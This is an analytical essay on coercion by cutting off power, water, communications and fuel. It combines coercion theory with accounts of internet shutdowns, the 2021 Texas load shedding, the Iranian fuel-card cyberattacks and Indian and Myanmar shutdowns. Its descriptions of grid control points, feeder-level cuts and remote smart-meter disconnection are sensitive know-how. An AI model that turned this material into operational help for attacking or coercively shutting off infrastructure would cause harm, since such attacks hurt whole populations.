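# Coercion by cutting off power, water, communications and supplies, with few or no ground forces

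## What does it mean to coerce people by cutting off infrastructure?

Infrastructure denial means deliberately cutting off a population or an institution from electricity, water, communications or supplies. Governments do it to regions of their own countries, as India and Myanmar have done with the internet. Armies do it to enemy cities, and the staff of a power company could do it to everyone the company supplies. It is a form of coercion when it comes with a demand that people do something, or stop doing something, and the harm will end if they comply. Part of its appeal is that whoever controls the supply may not need ground forces, meaning soldiers, police or militia physically present among the people under pressure. AI systems that run or attack networks might further reduce the number of people needed.

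The method sometimes works. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling describes a dispute from June 1945. French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans, and they announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. France meant to annex the area as a "minor frontier adjustment". Argument failed, and expelling an ally by force would have badly damaged the alliance. So President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message brought results.

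Schelling compares the tactic to a landlord turning off the water and electricity to get a tenant to leave. Removing the family by force risks a fight, whereas cutting off utilities leaves the tenant to decide to move out after enough evenings without them. A blockade has the same advantages. It does little on the first day, it gives the other side no single moment that demands a violent reply, and it makes the eventual damage look partly like the fault of whoever refuses to yield.

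### Coercion and incapacitation

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes brute force, which is taking what one wants, from coercion, which is making someone else hand it over. Whether brute force succeeds depends on the other side's strength, not its wishes. Coercion works on the victim's wants and fears, so it needs a victim who can still choose.

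Incapacitation is a form of brute force because it leaves a target unable to act, whether or not the target agrees to anything. The same instrument can incapacitate or coerce. Schelling's example is jail, which succeeds at keeping criminals out of mischief when many of them are behind bars, but succeeds at frightening people out of crime when very few are. An internet shutdown can also serve either purpose. A shutdown meant to keep protesters from finding one another has to last as long as they want to meet, whereas one meant as a penalty ends when they go home, so ideally it is brief or the government only has to threaten it.

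Tami Biddle observes in *Coercion Theory* (2020) that military professionals tend to dislike the fact that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, because they expect to hold the initiative themselves. Their discomfort has a basis, since once a coercer cuts off a city, the outcome depends on whether the city decides to give in.

It also matters who makes the decision. Schelling notes that during the raids on London in 1940, the bombs were pure violence to the people under them, but to Churchill's government they caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and making people late for work. A few casualties were not going to change Churchill's mind. A winter blackout could similarly make households miserable while leaving the cabinet with a backlog of repairs. If the demand is addressed to the cabinet, that misery matters only to the extent that ministers care about it or fear what the households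 will do.

### Punishment and military denial

In *Bombing to Win*, the political scientist Robert Pape (1996) tested a theory of coercion against thirty-three strategic air campaigns. He divides coercion into two main kinds, which he calls punishment and denial. Punishment increases the harm the target suffers by resisting, usually harm to civilians, and Pape expressly includes bombing or blockades that deprive residents of electrical power and water. Denial makes the target's military strategy fail, so that holding out no longer offers a prospect of winning. The fuller name, "military denial", distinguishes it from infrastructure denial, which is usually a means of punishment.

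He puts the target's reasoning into a short formula:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of resisting. B is the benefit the target hopes to keep or gain by resisting, and p(B) is the probability that continued resistance will secure it. C is the cost that resistance may bring, and p(C) is the probability of suffering it. The target concedes when R falls below zero.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a region is holding out for something it values at 100 and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. A power cut would do harm that the region puts at 30, and it is 90 per cent sure the cut will come. Resistance is then worth 50 minus 27, or 23, so the region holds out. The coercer can change that through punishment or military denial. Punishment means a longer or wider cut. If that raises the harm to 60, resistance is worth 50 minus 54, or −4, and the region concedes. Military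 denial means reducing the region's chance of success. If that chance falls to 20 per cent while the harm stays at 30, resistance is worth 20 minus 27, or −7, and the region concedes under the milder cut. Pape argues that B, the value the region places on its goal, is hard for a coercer to change because attachment to territory changes slowly or not at all.

In Pape's evidence, punishment rarely succeeds because it seldom inflicts enough harm. The bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which he calls the most devastating of all campaigns against civilians, killed 900,000 people out of 70 million, yet absenteeism in Japanese industry during 1945 was only about 8 per cent. People adapt by rationing, moving and finding substitutes for what has run short. They also don't reliably turn on their rulers. In German towns that escaped bombing, 62 per cent of people expressed trust in their national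 leaders, compared with 48 per cent in heavily bombed towns, a gap that Pape thinks was hardly decisive.

Those figures come from bombing, which is harsher than a power cut, so in that respect they suggest that a blackout is unlikely to win concessions. But households in the 1940s relied on electricity far less than households do now, and hardly at all on data networks. The figures show how much punishment societies have endured in the past, but we can't infer from them how much a modern city would endure if its pumps, phones and payment systems were all down together.

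Schelling and Pape also disagree, in effect, about slowness. Schelling considers the gradual build-up of a blockade a merit because it avoids provoking a fight. Pape regards gradual pressure as a diluted form of punishment because it gives the target time to adjust and tends to suggest that the coercer dare not go further. Both can be right about different targets. The French army in Italy had no other supplier, so delay favored Truman, whereas a country that can import generators is better able to use the time to adjust.

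The Aosta case also fits badly into Pape's scheme. Truman's cut-off was a penalty, but it was also military denial, because it fell on an army, which cannot hold a valley for long without supplies. According to an account in War on the Rocks, later scholars found Pape's categories too mechanistic, and cases like this one give that criticism some support. The categories are still useful for asking which term of the sum a particular cut changed.

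### The harm has to stop

Pape's formula rests on the unstated assumption that a target that concedes escapes the cost. Schelling requires that the victim's suffering "appear contingent on his behavior", so that he believes he can avoid it by complying. The coercer must also be able to stop or reverse the pressure, "or else there is no inducement". Pape allows for this problem elsewhere in his book, saying that coercion can succeed only when surrender costs less than resistance.

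Let q be the probability the target assigns to the harm continuing even after it complies. Conceding is then worth −C·q instead of zero, and the target gives in only if resisting is worth less than that. In the example of the harsher cut, resisting was worth −4. If the region thinks there is a 50% chance that the power will stay off even if it concedes, conceding is worth −30, so it does better to hold out.

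| Situation | Value of resisting (R) | Value of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cut, even chance of success | 23 | 0 | Resists |
| Harsher cut | −4 | 0 | Concedes |
| Mild cut, chance of success down to 0.2 | −7 | 0 | Concedes |
| Harsher cut, even chance that it continues after compliance | −4 | −30 | Resists |

The harsher cut fails if the region sees more than about one chance in fifteen that the power will stay off even after it complies, because resistance is then the better choice. Increasing the harm is a poor remedy because it makes both options worse. With an even chance of continued harm after compliance, the coercer would have to raise the harm from 60 to more than 125 before the region gave in. The region's choice depends on how much harm it expects to avoid by complying, which is C multiplied by the gap between p(C) and q.

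By the same reasoning, cutting off a whole area gives each resident almost no reason of her own to comply, because her lights stay off if she stops protesting while her neighbours carry on. The blackout has to work through leaders who can commit everyone, or through neighbours who pressure one another. An operator can avoid this problem if it can cut off households or accounts individually.

Recent work treats doubts of this kind as a main reason threats fail. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. Pauly attributes the failures partly to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat believable also make the promise to stop less believable. Targets may face several demands at once, so that giving way on one brings no relief from the others. They may face several coercers,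 any of whom could continue the punishment. They may also fear that a concession will reveal something and invite the next threat.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) looked for this pattern in a survey experiment. A nationally representative sample of Americans considered a hypothetical confrontation with China, in which China's relative power and record of restraint varied. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint made the assurances more credible. Answering questions about an imaginary crisis is different from making decisions during a real power cut, but the result fits the logic. An attacker that can black out a province at will can do it again next month, which makes its promise not to harder to believe.

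An open demand lets the target know what would end the harm, but it also makes giving in more humiliating. When Fidel Castro turned off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, leaving would have been, in Schelling's words, "a conspicuous act of submission". Schelling suggests that if a drought had dried up the same supply, the Americans might have left without seeming to submit to anyone.

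### Who makes the cut, and for what purpose

A state that controls its own utilities has the simplest way to cut service, which is to order the operator (the person or company that runs the network) to do it. It can restore service the same way, so people have reason to believe that it is able to, though after a cut they may doubt that service will stay on. Such a state usually also has police in the area, so when it gets what it wants, it is hard to tell how much the cut contributed.

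An outside attacker has to block, damage or break into a system that belongs to someone else. A navy can lift a blockade, but a bomber cannot restore a transformer it has destroyed, so the attacker can then offer only to do no further damage. That may be enough, since Schelling argues that people yield because they expect further harm. But it is a weaker offer than turning the power back on, and it gets weaker as fewer targets remain undamaged.

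Insiders who run a system can shut it off even though they don't own it. Schelling mentions vicious labour disputes among the familiar uses of the power to hurt, and a strike in a control room is an especially pure example. Insiders need no army to reach the equipment, but the police can usually reach them, and their coercion lasts only until someone else can get in and run the plant.

Any of these actors may want a concession, such as a withdrawal, a resignation or an end to protests. Only this aim is coercion in the strict sense. A government may instead want to stop opponents from organising, for example by arranging meetings or spreading news. This is incapacitation, and it can succeed completely without changing anyone's mind. A cut may also prepare for an assault by leaving defenders short of information or supplies before troops move in, but then the attacker relies mainly on the troops.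 A single shutdown can serve all these aims at once, and officials do not always say, or know, which they have in mind.

### What would count as success

For every case, we therefore need to ask whether the cut-off produced compliance, and how much of that compliance was due to forces already present or forces the target expected to arrive.

Showing that coercion succeeded takes more than showing that the power was cut and the protests later stopped. In Pauly's account, coercion succeeds only if the target would not have complied without the threat, so judging it always requires asking what would have happened otherwise. Pape counts coercion as a failure if the coercer gives up before the target concedes, if the pressure continues without result, or if the coercer imposes its demands only after completely defeating the target. By this standard, a siege that ends with the garrison overrun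 has failed as coercion, even if the besieger gets everything it wanted.

Pape's procedure is a good model for answering the second question. As he later described it, he asked of each air campaign whether military pressure had caused the target to accept the coercer's demands and, if so, what part air power had played compared with ground or naval power. The same questions apply to cutting off electricity or the internet. They matter most when a government acts against its own people, because Pape judges that quite small contingents of well-armed loyal forces can disperse or deter most mass movements. If the streets of a city without internet are quiet and there are armed police on the corners, the police may be the whole explanation. Forces that have yet to arrive can have a similar effect, since a target that expects an invasion may be yielding to that threat rather than to the cutoff.

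Schelling points out that the most successful threats are those that nobody has to carry out. A list of actual blackouts and blockades leaves out any case in which a quiet warning was enough, so it probably makes cutting off infrastructure look somewhat less effective than it is.

The Aosta Valley case does well by this test. The French did what Truman demanded, and they probably would not have left when they did without the threat to their supplies. Many American troops were in Italy, so the French could not have ruled out force altogether, but Truman chose the cut-off because he did not want to use those troops. The circumstances were unusually favorable, however, because the French depended on him completely, wanted only a small piece of territory, and had good reason to believe that an ally would resume deliveries.

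## How is an area cut off, and how many people does it take?

President Truman could stop the French army's supplies with a single instruction because Americans were delivering them. Modern phone, power and fuel networks can similarly be cut from a distance by whoever commands the few control rooms and data centres that serve millions of people. Water is partly an exception. But a cut meant as coercion has to affect the right people and end when they comply. Phone, power, fuel and water systems differ a good deal in how far they allow this, and in how much work has to be done on site.

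### Communications

Most internet shutdowns begin with a government order to licensed phone companies and internet providers, whose engineers then change settings on the companies' equipment. The government needs hardly anyone beyond the official who signs the order, because the companies already employ people who can carry it out. A company that refuses may lose its licence.

*A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten 2022), written for the digital rights group Access Now, sorts the methods into eight kinds. One of the oldest is withdrawing routes. Networks on the internet find one another through announcements, exchanged by their routers, of which addresses each can reach. If the routers at a country's international gateways stop making those announcements, or discard all traffic to and from a list of networks, data has no path in or out. Gabon lost its internet this way for 28 hours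 during a coup attempt in January 2019, when about three quarters of the country's addresses disappeared from the global routing system. On election day in Benin that year, four large networks went offline for about 20 hours.

Route withdrawal suits a whole country but works badly on a small district. As Björksten explains, both the withdrawal and its reversal take time to spread from router to router. Many routing protocols also steer traffic around a broken link automatically, which makes it harder to isolate one town. Routers carry other countries' traffic too, so the disruption can extend beyond the border.

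Shutdowns in a city or province usually target mobile data. An operator can switch off data and leave voice calls working, so people can't post video from a protest but can still call an ambulance. Fixed-line internet in offices may keep working too. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open access to the internet, says the easiest way to make a local cut is to reconfigure the network, without powering down or damaging any equipment.

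Some authorities have nonetheless cut the electricity. Early in the Arab Spring, Access Now's helpline staff observed that the Syrian authorities often shut down the power grid where a street protest was due. In Borneo in May 2013, people who contacted the helpline reported that officials had powered off the cell towers around key polling stations. Björksten suggests that this can be simpler than a more sophisticated local shutdown, and that a state that controls the local power utility may not trust a phone company with headquarters abroad. Which method is easier therefore probably depends on whether the utility's staff or the phone company's staff will follow the order.

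A government can also slow the service down, which engineers call throttling. An internet provider reduces the speed of its whole network, or of particular apps, until they are almost useless. Photos and video suffer first because they need the most capacity. Global Voices' *Internet disruption* (2020) quotes Access Now's judgement that throttling is much harder to verify than other shutdowns, since bad connections are normal in places with poor infrastructure. This helps a government that wants to deny responsibility, but it makes throttling less useful for winning a concession, because people who can't tell a penalty from an ordinary bad connection have no reason to change their behaviour.

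Filtering is the most selective method. Devices in the network read the addressing information on each piece of traffic and block whatever matches a list, which can be as narrow as one messaging service. Whitelisting instead blocks everything that is not on the list. In principle this lets a government cut off the public while its ministries and banks stay online, and Iran's national network is the most ambitious attempt to make that practical. Whitelisting takes more skilled work than withdrawing routes, because somebody has to know which services the banks depend on, including those abroad, and keep the list current. Even ordinary filtering is uneven when each provider runs its own devices, and Björksten says that a nationwide system needs constant maintenance from the company that sold it. A more precise cut therefore tends to need more people, most of them desk staff.

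Operators can usually reverse a change of settings within hours, but physical damage lasts until somebody repairs it. In 2018, a fire that the telecoms company Orange called sabotage destroyed submarine cable connections at its technical centre in Abidjan, and service was unavailable for weeks. During Malawi's 2019 election, unknown people attacked fibre-optic cables with an axe while officials were transmitting the results. Anyone can use an axe without a licence or training, which is why Björksten regards sabotage as the only route open to rebels and others who have no authority over an operator.

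A government that can restore service doesn't always do so. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace observes that short disruptions are turning into lasting controls in many countries. This trend raises q, the chance in the earlier formula that the harm outlasts compliance, and weakens the next threat.

### Electricity

In Great Britain, electricity passes through several layers of control between the power station and the home. A national control centre balances supply and demand every second. According to Leslie's *Future of GB's Electricity National Control Centre*, it issues around 200 instructions an hour to the 300 to 400 generators in the balancing market. A second centre manages the high-voltage lines. National Grid's *Our control centre* says that its engineers there remotely operate more than 300 substations and over 7,000 kilometres of overhead line.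 Regional distribution companies then deliver the power to homes. An order to black out one town would normally go to the distribution company. The national centres could cut off power to a whole region, but with much less control over who lost it.

The winter storm that struck Texas in February 2021 shows how a very large deliberate power cut works, though this one was not meant to coerce anyone. As power stations failed in the cold, ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of the state, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, a measure called load shedding. The City of San Antonio's *Community Emergency Preparedness Committee Report* (2021) records that ERCOT declared its highest emergency level at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February and within 50 minutes had ordered cuts of 10,500 megawatts, which peaked at 20,000 megawatts later that day. In Harris County, which contains most of Houston, the cuts came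 to 4,966 megawatts and affected 1.39 million customers, according to the federal outage data in Secure the Grid's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021).

Few people gave those orders. ERCOT's *Shift Supervisor Desk Operating Procedure* (2021) has one supervisor overseeing operators at six desks. It doesn't say how many operators work at each desk, but if there is one at each, seven people are on duty at a time. Filling one seat around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so the full roster would be around 35.

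But ERCOT's operators did not disconnect anyone themselves. Its chief executive, Bill Magness, said in a briefing transcribed by Rev (2021) that transmission operators "are the ones who implement those outages". Each has its own control room, whose staff have to accept the order and decide which lines to open. The work continued after the lights went out. ERCOT slides reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair show more than 16,500 control-room calls with generators and transmission owners during the emergency, against about 5,000 in a normal week. Seven people can start a blackout on that scale only if hundreds of others do as they ask.

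#### Why a hospital and its neighbours lose power together

A substation sends electricity out along several local lines, called feeders or circuits, each serving many streets. The breaker at the start of the feeder is often the last switch that a control room can work remotely, so everything on the line goes off together. A hospital usually shares its feeder with the surrounding houses, because companies lay out lines by geography and a separate line for each important building would be expensive. An operator who wants to keep the hospital's power on therefore has to keep it on for the neighbours too.

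San Antonio's municipal utility, CPS Energy, had to shed about 1,358 megawatts and spread the cuts over 274 circuits, or about 5 megawatts per circuit even if all of them were off at once. At roughly 3.6 kilowatts per customer, based on the Harris County figures, a circuit serves something like 1,400 homes and businesses. This is a rough estimate, since a factory and a flat each count as one customer, but it suggests the size of the smallest group that a coercer could cut off by switching feeders. Targeting one dissident this way would also cut off about 1,400 other customers.

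The exemptions also increased the burden on everyone else. According to ERCOT's slides, utilities had trouble rotating the outages, partly because so many circuits carried critical loads. In San Antonio the automated rotation system failed because when power returned to a circuit, demand exceeded supply and the circuit tripped again. The utility had more success when it re-energised circuits manually.

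A bad mistake could black out the whole grid. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, or the frequency of the current moves away from its normal value, 60 hertz in the United States. Texas fell below 59.4 hertz that night, and the grid came within seconds of a system-wide failure, according to the City of San Antonio report. Recovery from a total collapse begins with power stations that can start without outside electricity, so Britain's operator must keep enough of them available in every zone (NESO, *Future of the Electricity National Control Centre*, 2019). Someone who meant to black out one province but brought down the whole country's grid would find it hard to promise a quick return to normal.

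#### Switching off one house

Smart meters remove the feeder problem because many contain a switch that lets the electricity company cut off a single home remotely. The switch is there mainly so that the company can move customers who don't pay onto a prepayment tariff without a court order and a home visit. Italy's ENEL had installed more than 30 million smart meters by the time Anderson and Fuloria published *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Britain was then planning to route all meter communications through a single government hub, from which officials could enforce power cuts household by household. Anderson and Fuloria noted that such a system could share out a shortage more fairly, since homes near a surgery or a police station would no longer escape the cuts. They also warned that a government could use it to black out families that missed an energy-saving target.

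Individual switches also avoid the weakness of area-wide cuts described earlier, because each resident's electricity can depend on her own actions. A state using them this way would still need staff or software to track which account belonged to whom and who had complied.

An outsider could seize the same switch. In Anderson and Fuloria's hypothetical worst case, an attacker takes over the head-end, turns off tens of millions of meters and locks the companies out of them. Electricians then have to go from house to house, wiring around the meters, and some homes wait weeks for power. In such a case, a handful of people could cause an outage that takes a very large number of electricians to repair.

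Their proposed defences include requiring several parties to approve sensitive commands and capping how many meters anyone can take over in a day. A cap of a few thousand a day would slow an attacker, but it would also slow recovery. At 4,000 a day, moving four million customers to the control of an uncompromised company would take nearly three years. Someone would therefore need the power to lift the cap in an emergency, and that power would need protecting too. Their simplest idea is to replace compulsory switch-offs during shortages with steep price rises lasting a couple of hours, which would leave an attacker with less to abuse.

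#### When the control room goes blind

Disabling a control room doesn't by itself turn anything off, because breakers stay as they are until somebody or something moves them. On the afternoon of 15 February, during the Texas emergency, an operator in Travis County reported that its control centre had completely lost the ability to monitor or control its system. According to federal data, the problem lasted more than two and a half hours and no customers lost power as a result. The danger is that operators can't respond if another fault occurs before control is restored.

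If grid operators can't restore remote control, or no longer trust it, they have to run equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015 when they went out to substations to restore power. Putting one person at each of National Grid's 300 or so substations would take 300 people at a time and about 1,500 on a round-the-clock roster, compared with the 35 or so estimated for ERCOT's control room. The comparison is crude, because crews can leave many sites unattended for long stretches, while other sites may need more than one person to work safely. Still, the difference is large enough to show that remote control saves a lot of labor, and that a coercer would need many more people if the regular staff walked out or the system stopped responding.

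### Water

A city treats its water and pumps it into tanks on high ground, from which it flows down to the taps by gravity. Cutting off the supply means stopping the treatment or the pumps, or closing valves in the pipes. A control room can usually run the large pumps remotely. But many of the valves that isolate a few streets are underground and need a worker with a key, so cutting off only those streets takes crews, who have to work in front of the people they are cutting off.

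Water tanks delay the effect of stopping the pumps. Taps can keep running for hours, sometimes longer, and households that expect trouble will fill their baths. The delay gives the target time to give in before anyone goes thirsty, but it also weakens the initial shock.

When CPS Energy began rotating power outages in San Antonio in 2021, it unintentionally cut off pumping stations belonging to the water utility, which was CPS Energy's largest customer and had received no warning. The service area rises 1,400 feet from southeast to northwest, so the utility had to pump water uphill from one station to the next. The lowest station, which was already on CPS Energy's list of critical assets, lost power, and none of the stations above it could then supply water.

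The heating strips then lost power and the pressure sensors froze, so operators no longer knew how much water was in the pipes and tanks. They sent out crews to measure pressure by hand. On the third day the utility told the whole city to boil its water, because contamination can get into the system when pressure drops too far.

Most customers had electricity again by Thursday 18 February, but some neighbourhoods on high ground waited until Sunday for water because crews had to restore the stations one after another. The cold caused some of the delay by freezing exposed pipes, and a blackout in mild weather would presumably do less damage. But refilling a drained system is slow in any season, so someone who cuts off a city's water can't restore it on the day the city gives in. Backup generators would prevent much of this. The water utility estimated that they would cost $10 million for a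 single pumping station, and its consultants estimated $200 million for most of the system. Neither estimate includes fuel storage.

### Fuel and other supplies

Stopping a road tanker remotely is hard, but attackers can much more easily reach the systems that control who may buy the fuel, as they have done twice in Iran.

Iranian motorists carry government-issued cards that entitle them to a monthly quota of cheap petrol. On 26 October 2021 an attack disabled the system that processes the cards. Drivers reportedly saw the message "cyberattack 64411", the number of a hotline run by the office of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. USIP's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack* says the outage affected all 4,300 stations in the country, but some smaller sellers were unaffected because they had never joined the network. OPB's *Iran says cyberattack closes gas stations across country* (2021)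 reported that cash-only stations kept pumping.

The stations had plenty of petrol, but the cyberattack had cut them off from the card system used to sell it at the subsidised price. The Oil Ministry sent teams to set the pumps to work offline. By the next day nearly 3,000 stations could sell fuel that way, though only at the full price, which was more than double the subsidised one, and only 220 had been reconnected to the card system, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran Struggles to Relaunch Petrol Stations After Cyberattack* (2021). *Gas stations returning to normal as Iran confirms cyberattack* (2021), from the state broadcaster Press TV, claimed that the queues in large cities had cleared on the first day, but SecurityWeek still reported long queues on the second. Reconnecting every station took a week, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran Says Fuel System Running Again After Cyber Attack*.

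Another cyberattack hit Iran's petrol stations on 18 December 2023. Middle East Eye's *Iran* reports that the fuel system was disconnected at 9:40 a.m. Officials variously said that the attack had disrupted 60, 70 or 90 per cent of stations. As before, the ministry sent out special teams and switched the pumps to manual operation. The deputy oil minister expected repairs to take six or seven hours. A Reuters story published the same day in The Express Tribune, *Iran petrol stations hit by cyberattack, oil minister says* (2023), reported that 1,650 of the 3,800 stations under the ministry's supervision were operating.

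Both attacks interrupted fuel sales across a large country without any attackers at the petrol stations. Neither is a convincing example of coercion. Nobody had claimed the first attack when the queues formed, and an unidentified attacker has no way to collect a concession. Billboards in Isfahan carried the message "Khamenei! Where is our gas?", which suggests an attempt to turn drivers against their rulers more than an offer to stop. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed the 2023 attack and cited Iran's conduct in the region. According to The Media Line, the group also said it had limited the damage to protect emergency services. If the ministry's estimate for the repairs was roughly right, the disruption would soon have ended, leaving the attackers with nothing to offer in return for a concession.

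The Iranian government is better placed than any hacker to use this system for coercion. It issues the cards, so it could presumably suspend those of a single province or driver and reactivate them once the people affected comply. A driver without a card could still pay the full price, so a suspension would be more like a fine than a cut-off.

Ports and delivery companies are similarly vulnerable because they rely on software to assign containers to cranes and destinations to drivers. If the software fails, the goods are still there, and staff can move some of them slowly using paper lists. An authority can also close a port or a road by decree, but then it needs customs officers or police to turn people away, and enough of them to stop the smugglers who will try to get through.

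### How one failure leads to others

Water, communications and supplies all depend on electricity. Without it, pumps stop, and cell towers fail once their batteries run down. Björksten notes that the power cuts that Russian-linked hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 also took down communications networks. Large users such as hospitals and data centres have diesel generators, but the diesel arrives by truck, and they have to order and pay for it over networks that may also be failing. Power generation in turn depends on fuel supplies. CPS Energy lost more than 25,000 megawatt-hours of generation during the 2021 storm because its gas-fired plants ran short of fuel.

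Communications matter most during the repair. Customer service staff at San Antonio's water utility were working from home and, like everyone else, kept losing power and internet, so they could not take calls reliably or find out how the repairs were going.

A government that cuts off a region depends on the same networks as its opponents. Its police stations are on ordinary feeders and its officers carry ordinary phones. Card payments stop when the data connection does, which hurts shopkeepers who support the government as much as those who don't. A data centre in the blacked-out area may hold the tax records of people who live elsewhere. The government can list sites to exempt, but such lists are incomplete and don't always work. San Antonio's most important pumping station lost power despite being on one. A longer list also leaves more of the target population with power, because the neighbours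 of every exempt building stay connected.

All this gives the controller its own reasons to end a cut early. A target that knows this may decide to wait, particularly if it has cash, stored water and a few generators. The controller can reduce the pressure on itself by building separate lines and networks for its own institutions beforehand, but these take years to build and add more sites to guard.

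| System | Where control sits | Who gives and carries out the order | Smallest practical target | Time to restore | Work that needs people on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | Operators' network centres and international gateways | Government orders; operators' engineers change settings | One service or account; mobile data in one district | Usually hours; weeks after physical damage | Repairing cables; powering towers |
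| Electricity | National, transmission and distribution control rooms | Grid operator or government orders; utilities open breakers | One feeder, perhaps 1,400 customers; one home with smart meters | Minutes to hours if the grid is stable; days or weeks if crews must visit equipment | Running substations by hand; repairs; replacing meters |
| Water | Treatment works and pumping stations | Government or utility orders; utility staff stop pumps or close valves | A pressure zone remotely; a few streets by hand | Days once pipes and tanks have drained | Closing street valves; checking pressure; refilling in stages |
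| Fuel and logistics | Payment, entitlement and dispatch software; ports and depots | Ministry or company orders; administrators block sales, or police block roads | One card or account | Hours for partial manual sales; a week for full service in Iran in 2021 | Switching pumps to offline sales; moving goods; enforcing closures |

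## What did regional internet shutdowns do in India and Myanmar?

A government can cut off mobile data in a district with a signed order and a few engineers, and India and Myanmar do it more often than any other countries. Access Now and its partner organisations compile incidents from technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. In *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar accounted for 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India for 65, India's lowest total since 2017.

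These totals are a poor measure of severity, because a two-hour cut in one town and a year without data across a province can each count as one incident. Counting rules also differ. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* lists only 916 events over seven years. Nearly half were in India, and about 71 per cent lasted a day or less. The long shutdowns in Kashmir, Manipur and Rakhine are therefore unusual, but they are the best cases for studying coercion because the pressure had time to build.

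Indian police and soldiers were present in nearly all the places where India shut down the internet, whereas Myanmar's army shut it down in many places that it was losing or had already lost. Comparing the two countries helps to separate the effects of a shutdown from those of the police and soldiers around it.

### Who may order a shutdown in India

India issued its first rules specifically for shutdowns in 2017. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017) required the order to come from a home secretary, the senior civil servant in the central government's home ministry or a state's equivalent department. If there was no time for that, a less senior official could sign the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours. A committee of other officials then reviewed it.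 The rules did not require the government to publish anything, and they originally set no limit on how long a shutdown could last.

India's Supreme Court tightened the rules on shutdowns in January 2020, after the newspaper editor Anuradha Bhasin challenged the one in Kashmir. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the court held that the constitution protects online speech and trade, so the government may restrict them only when necessary and proportionate. The court ruled out indefinite suspensions and told the government to publish its orders and review them periodically.

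Even a complete shutdown remained lawful if it was temporary and passed the court's tests, according to the case summary by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020). The judges did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir. According to Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, the government never gave the court the orders it was defending, and the court did not penalise it.

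India's new rules of November 2024 left the power to order shutdowns with the home secretaries. As The Indian Express' *Delhi internet shutdown* explains, the government must now publish every order, with its reasons, the area and services it covers, and a duration of no more than 15 days. Officials must first consider whether other reasonable means would work. A committee must meet within five days and can cancel an unlawful order. For central government orders, the committee consists of the cabinet secretary and two other senior civil servants, so the government is reviewing itself. The rules do not expressly require the committee to publish its findings. Officials can also extend a shutdown beyond 15 days by issuing another order when one runs out.

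*Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) found that most of the state governments responsible for the 428 shutdowns recorded between 2020 and 2024 were still failing to publish their orders as required. In October 2026, Delhi police marked their instructions for a shutdown "Top Secret".

The Union home secretary approved a police request for that shutdown. A deputy commissioner of police wrote to designated contacts at four phone companies, telling them to switch off mobile data for 24 hours within four kilometres of a crossing in central Delhi.

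### Kashmir, 2019 to 2021

On 5 August 2019, the Indian government revoked the constitutional autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir Valley. Pakistan also claims the Muslim-majority state, and insurgents had fought Indian rule there for three decades. Officials said they cut communications to stop militants from coordinating and rumours from bringing out crowds. HuffPost India's *Kashmir blackout could backfire* reported weeks later that some landlines were working again, but mobile and internet services were still off in many parts.

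After the Supreme Court's ruling in January 2020, the authorities restored only 2G mobile data, which is too slow for most video, and at first allowed access to only a few hundred whitelisted sites. They dropped the whitelist in March but kept the speed limit into the pandemic, and petitioners went back to court to ask for 4G. In May, the Supreme Court of India (2020) spoke of balancing national security against human rights and referred the question to a committee of senior officials. Full 4G service returned in February 2021, eighteen months after the cut began.

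The shutdown would have made little sense as coercion because it came with no demand. The government was changing the region's status whatever Kashmiris did, and nothing they did could reliably restore phone service. The government aimed to incapacitate them by preventing them from organising an uprising, and it can claim some success. No unrest followed on the scale of 2016, when the killing of Burhan Wani, a young militant commander, set off months of protest in which around 90 people died.

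But the government had also sent in tens of thousands of extra troops, severely restricted movement and detained thousands of people, including three former chief ministers. In 2016 the authorities had also cut mobile internet for months, and the protests continued. The 2019 cut was more complete, so it may have done more, but the troops and early arrests seem at least as likely to explain the difference. Even then, thousands of people marched in the Soura district of Srinagar within days, and residents dug trenches to keep the police out.

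The harm was large, though hard to attribute to the shutdown alone. The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry put business losses over the first four months at more than $2 billion, which includes losses from curfews and strikes. In the first weeks, many families could not phone for an ambulance, and doctors could not call colleagues for advice. When Covid-19 arrived, doctors complained that they struggled to download treatment guidelines over 2G.

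Keeping people off the internet can also take more police than switching it off. One office can order a block that covers millions of people, but finding those who get around it means stopping them in the street. On 29 December 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir imposed a two-month ban on unauthorised virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise internet traffic so that it can get past a block. Rosson and Anthonio report that police penalised around 800 users, in some cases after searching their phones for banned apps.

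### Manipur, from 2023

In Manipur, a small state on the border with Myanmar, the mostly Hindu Meiteis live largely in the Imphal valley and the mostly Christian Kukis in the surrounding hills. Fighting between them broke out on 3 May 2023. The state government cut mobile data and then broadband, saying it wanted to stop rumours and videos from mobilising mobs. Broadband returned with conditions in July. Mobile data came back briefly in September, went off again during protests over the killing of two students, and returned to most of the state only in December.

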